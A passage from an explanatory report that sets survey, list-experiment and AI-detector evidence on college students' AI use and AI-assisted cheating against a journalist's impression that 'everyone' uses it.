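Hsu's "everyone" is about right if it means that nearly all students have tried AI for a class. In 2025 the news site Inside Higher Ed surveyed 1,047 students at 166 American two- and four-year colleges. Ticong (2025), in *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a ’24/7 Tutor’*, reports that 85 percent had used AI for coursework in the past year, most often for brainstorming (55 percent), asking it questions as they would a tutor (50 percent) and studying for exams (46 percent).

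British figures are higher still. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, had the polling firm Savanta survey 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95 percent used AI in at least one way and 94 percent used it to help with assessed work. The report's sponsor, Kortext, sells AI study products to universities and has an interest in their believing that students already use AI. HEPI's previous survey, cited in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025), had put use for assessments at 88 percent. HEPI published that earlier survey four months before Hsu's essay, so some statistics existed when he spoke, though not about American students.

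These percentages count students who tried ChatGPT once along with those who use it every night. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon cite surveys by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57 percent of American undergraduates used AI weekly. At some colleges, though, many students don't use it. In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 28 percent of students had not used a generative AI tool that school year, and only 13 percent used one often or very often. Among humanities majors, 48 percent had not used one. St. Olaf is a small liberal arts college, like Bard, and it would be inaccurate to say that "everyone" in its English classes uses AI.

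### Submitting a chatbot's text

Far fewer students say they submit what a chatbot writes. In the Inside Higher Ed survey, 25 percent had used AI to complete assignments and 19 percent had generated full essays, according to Slashdot's *85% of College Students Report AI Use*. In the HEPI survey, the share who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025 and 12 percent in 2026, though some of these students may have had permission.

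The newest American figures come from Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, economics researchers at Dartmouth College, who surveyed a national sample of 1,003 college students in September 2026. They asked students about their own AI use and their peers'. The table gives some of the answers, as reported by Whitford (2026) in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

| Use of AI | Students who do it themselves | Students who say their peers do it |
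|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarizing readings | 39% | 60% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Getting problem set answers without trying to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting in AI text with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |

Nearly three times as many students admit to drafting essays with AI as to pasting in its text. Presumably many of them rework the draft and so don't think of it as pasting. Some may have pasted text without realizing it, as two of Kim and colleagues' students had. Researchers will find a much bigger problem if they ask students about drafting than if they ask about pasting.

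The gap between what students report about themselves and about their peers is harder to explain. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think that some students are hiding their own cheating, but that students may also overestimate how much others cheat. A third possibility is that students report the worst behavior they have seen. If 8 percent of students paste in AI text, a student who knows the habits of eight classmates has about an even chance of knowing at least one who does, which would produce the 50 percent in the table without anyone lying. But by the same arithmetic, nearly every student should know someone who uses AI to explain concepts, and only 58 percent said that their peers did. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon likewise note that students' answers about themselves and their peers match well for some other uses, though they cannot rule out this third explanation.

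The order of the questions may also have affected students' answers. According to Dartmouth (2026), which funded the survey, students answered questions about their peers before questions about themselves. A student who has just said that classmates paste in AI text might find it easier to admit doing the same, or might want to look better than them.

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment at Middlebury, about 1.7 times as many students had used AI for drafting as said so. As a rough estimate, if the national sample underreported in the same proportion, the true figure for drafting would be about 39 percent instead of 23. The Middlebury students had permission to use AI and little reason to hide it, so students who fear punishment might underreport by more.

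Students' beliefs about their peers matter even if they are wrong. In the national sample, 39 percent felt they had to use AI because their peers did, and 70 percent said AI had made take-home work unfair. Among students about to enter Dartmouth, only 14 percent felt that pressure.

Only 4 percent of the national sample studied arts and humanities, so the survey provides little evidence about students who write literature papers for their major. It is better evidence about students like Alex, who take literature courses because they are required.

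### Knowingly breaking a rule

Students may lie when asked whether they have cheated. A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive act is without asking anyone to admit to it. Newton, who works at Swansea University's medical school, used one in August 2024 to survey British undergraduates in their second year or above.

Newton divided the students into two groups. One group read six harmless statements, such as that the student wears glasses for reading. The other group read the same six plus a seventh, that the student had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. Students reported only how many of the statements were true of them. A count of 7 would have revealed that a student had cheated, so Newton offered "0 or 7" as a single answer.

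The groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference between their average counts comes from the added statement. In an invented example, the group with the short list averages 2.00 true statements and the group with the longer list averages 2.09. The difference of 0.09 means that about 9 percent of the second group had cheated, though nobody can tell which students did.

Newton estimated by this method that 21.9 percent of students had cheated with AI. When he asked the group with the short list directly, only 8.9 percent said they had, and another 9.4 percent said they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, had found almost the same gap among Vietnamese undergraduates, with an estimate of 23.7 percent against 9.6 percent when students were asked directly.

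The method protects students but makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. Newton's estimate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 35 percent. His survey alone is therefore weak evidence that students lied when he asked them directly, but the Vietnamese result makes it more convincing.

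Newton also let students decide for themselves what counted as cheating, and they disagreed, as Kim and colleagues' students did. One student who asked AI questions when stuck, to make sure the work was right, called it cheating. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and divide up the hours left before the deadline, and said this was not cheating. Of the 178 students who described what they had done, 44 used AI mainly for planning and 29 had it write most of what they submitted. The 21.9 percent is an estimate of how many students thought they had cheated, so it probably includes some who had not and leaves out some who had.

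Igor Chirikov and colleagues at Cornell and the University of Technology Sydney published the largest study, on a narrower question, in Science in May 2026. More than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities had answered their survey in the spring of 2024. Kapoor, writing about the study for the University of California, Berkeley, reports that about two-thirds of the students used AI and almost 40 percent used it at least monthly. The researchers also asked about cheating indirectly, and estimated that at least 9 percent of the students who used AI had cheated with it. Since about a third of the students did not use AI, that would be about 6 percent of all students.

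Cheating was much more common among students who used AI daily (26 percent) than among those who used it monthly (7 percent). Chirikov told Kapoor that he does not know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often. By this estimate, about three in four daily users had not knowingly cheated, so a student who constantly uses a chatbot is not necessarily cheating as Alex did.

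Sara Brownell and Benjamin Chan of Arizona State University's School of Life Sciences criticized the study in *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Students were asked whether they had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that it might not be allowed. Brownell and Chan argue that this covers a paper or a lab report but misses a student who looks up the answer to a multiple-choice question. Only 5 percent of biology students reported cheating, perhaps because large biology courses rely on questions with one correct answer. This is a good objection to comparing fields, and it suggests that the 9 percent figure is too low for all AI-assisted cheating. It matters less for essays, which the question describes well.

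Brownell and Chan also object that the data were two years old when Science published them. Chatbots began to handle images and audio in May 2024, and models that reason through problems followed in September. They consider the findings obsolete for decisions about teaching. Chirikov largely agrees on this point, saying the data felt like they came "from a past life already." He also called the figures conservative, because they count only students who recognized that what they did was not allowed.

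Changes in students' habits may matter more than improvements in chatbots, since ChatGPT could already write a passable college essay in early 2024. In Britain, the share of students who put AI text into assessed work rose from 3 percent in HEPI's 2024 survey to 8 percent in its 2025 survey. If American students' habits changed at a roughly similar rate, the 9 percent figure was out of date by the time Hsu met Alex and Eugene.

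### Evidence from the writing itself

Some researchers have looked for signs of AI use in students' writing instead of asking students about it. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (Mak and Walasek, 2025) analyzed 4,820 reports that 2,000 British psychology students wrote between 2016 and 2025. It counted eight words that ChatGPT tends to overuse, including "delve," "crucial," "intricate" and "underscore." The words became much more common between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025.

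Students probably did not use AI less in 2025, since every survey showed use growing. Mak and Walasek suggest that students may have been hiding the traces. By then "delve" was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and a student could delete it or tell the chatbot to avoid it. Newer chatbots may also have used these words less. The counts cannot show what percentage of students used AI. The University of Warwick, where Mak teaches, notes that the analysis shows how writing changed across whole cohorts, not which students used AI.

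*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure, comparing dozens of features of grammar and style in 1,619 reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University with those in text generated by four chatbot models. The project and its datasets stayed the same from 2021 to 2025, but the students' writing moved toward the chatbots' style, mostly in the first and last fifths of the reports. Those are roughly the introduction and conclusion, where students have to write general prose rather than describe a graph or a model.

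Students could keep their reports out of the research, and those who had used AI had a reason to. But about 12 percent of the reports are missing from the semesters before ChatGPT and about 11 percent from 2024 and 2025, so there was no large increase in opting out. A more serious problem is that the students' style also moved closer to that of published statisticians, so some of the change could be better writing, although it would be a strange coincidence if students had suddenly improved in the same years that chatbots spread.

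AI detectors can use writing style to estimate what share of writers used AI. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran the detector GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Each applicant wrote five short essays and signed a statement that, from 2023 on, ruled out generative AI. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified, with high confidence, as written mainly by AI. The share was 39 percent for domestic applicants and 69 percent for international ones.

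A count across thousands of essays is more reliable than a detector's result for a single essay, because Isley and colleagues could test the detector on applications from before ChatGPT, when a chatbot could hardly have written the essays. It flagged almost none of them. They also found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

The 56 percent figure is probably too low. Companies tune detectors to avoid false accusations, so the detectors miss some generated text, and some services now rewrite AI text to look human. Isley and colleagues also left out essays that mixed human and AI writing. Detectors analyze only wording, so they may find nothing if a chatbot supplies the thesis and outline but the student writes every sentence. But GPTZero also classifies an applicant's own essay as AI-written if a chatbot rewrote it, so not all of the 56 percent had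 a chatbot write an essay from scratch.

Applicants to a master's program have more at stake than undergraduates writing a class paper, and they were counted if even one of their five essays was generated. Still, more than half of them apparently broke a rule they had signed, which makes it hard to take the 8 or 12 percent in student surveys at face value. In a survey that Isley and colleagues cite, 30 percent of college applicants said they had used AI on their personal essays, and a fifth of those, or only 6 percent of all applicants, had it produce a final draft.

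### Hsu's impressions against the figures

Hsu told WNYC that everyone seemed to use AI in some capacity, that its use was not slowing down, and that some students used it for nobler purposes, such as research. The surveys support these claims, except that some students did not use AI. His description of Alex and Eugene as typical college students is less well supported if it refers to their AI use. None of the surveys measured how many students have a chatbot do 90 percent of the work for a course, but the closest figure, the 25 percent who used AI to complete assignments, suggests that Alex belonged to a large minority.

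| Source | Population and date | Question or measure | Result | Hsu's impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside Higher Ed, in Ticong and Slashdot | 1,047 US students, 2025 | Used AI for coursework in the past year; generated full essays | 85%; 19% | Supports near-universal use, mostly for milder purposes |
| HEPI, in Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates, December 2025 | Used AI for assessed work; included AI text directly | 94%; 12% | Supports near-universal and growing use |
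| St. Olaf College | Students at one US college, 2026 | Never used generative AI that school year | 28% | Counts against "everyone" |
| Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon | 1,003 US students, September 2026 | Draft essays with AI; paste in its text with little editing | 23%; 8% | Suggests that Alex was not typical |
| Newton | UK undergraduates past their first year, August 2024 | Cheated with AI in the past 12 months, by list experiment | 21.9% | Suggests that cheating is common but not universal |
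| Chirikov and colleagues, in Kapoor | Over 95,000 students at 20 US universities, spring 2024 | Submitted AI content as their own, knowing it might not be allowed | At least 9% of AI users | Suggests that most AI users did not knowingly cheat |
| Mak and Walasek | 2,000 UK psychology students, 2016–2025 | Frequency of eight words typical of ChatGPT | Rose until 2024, fell in 2025 | Supports widespread use, but gives no percentage |
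| Isley and colleagues | Applicants to one US master's program, 2025 | At least one of five essays mainly AI-written, by AI detector | 56% | Supports growing use, and suggests that surveys miss much of it |
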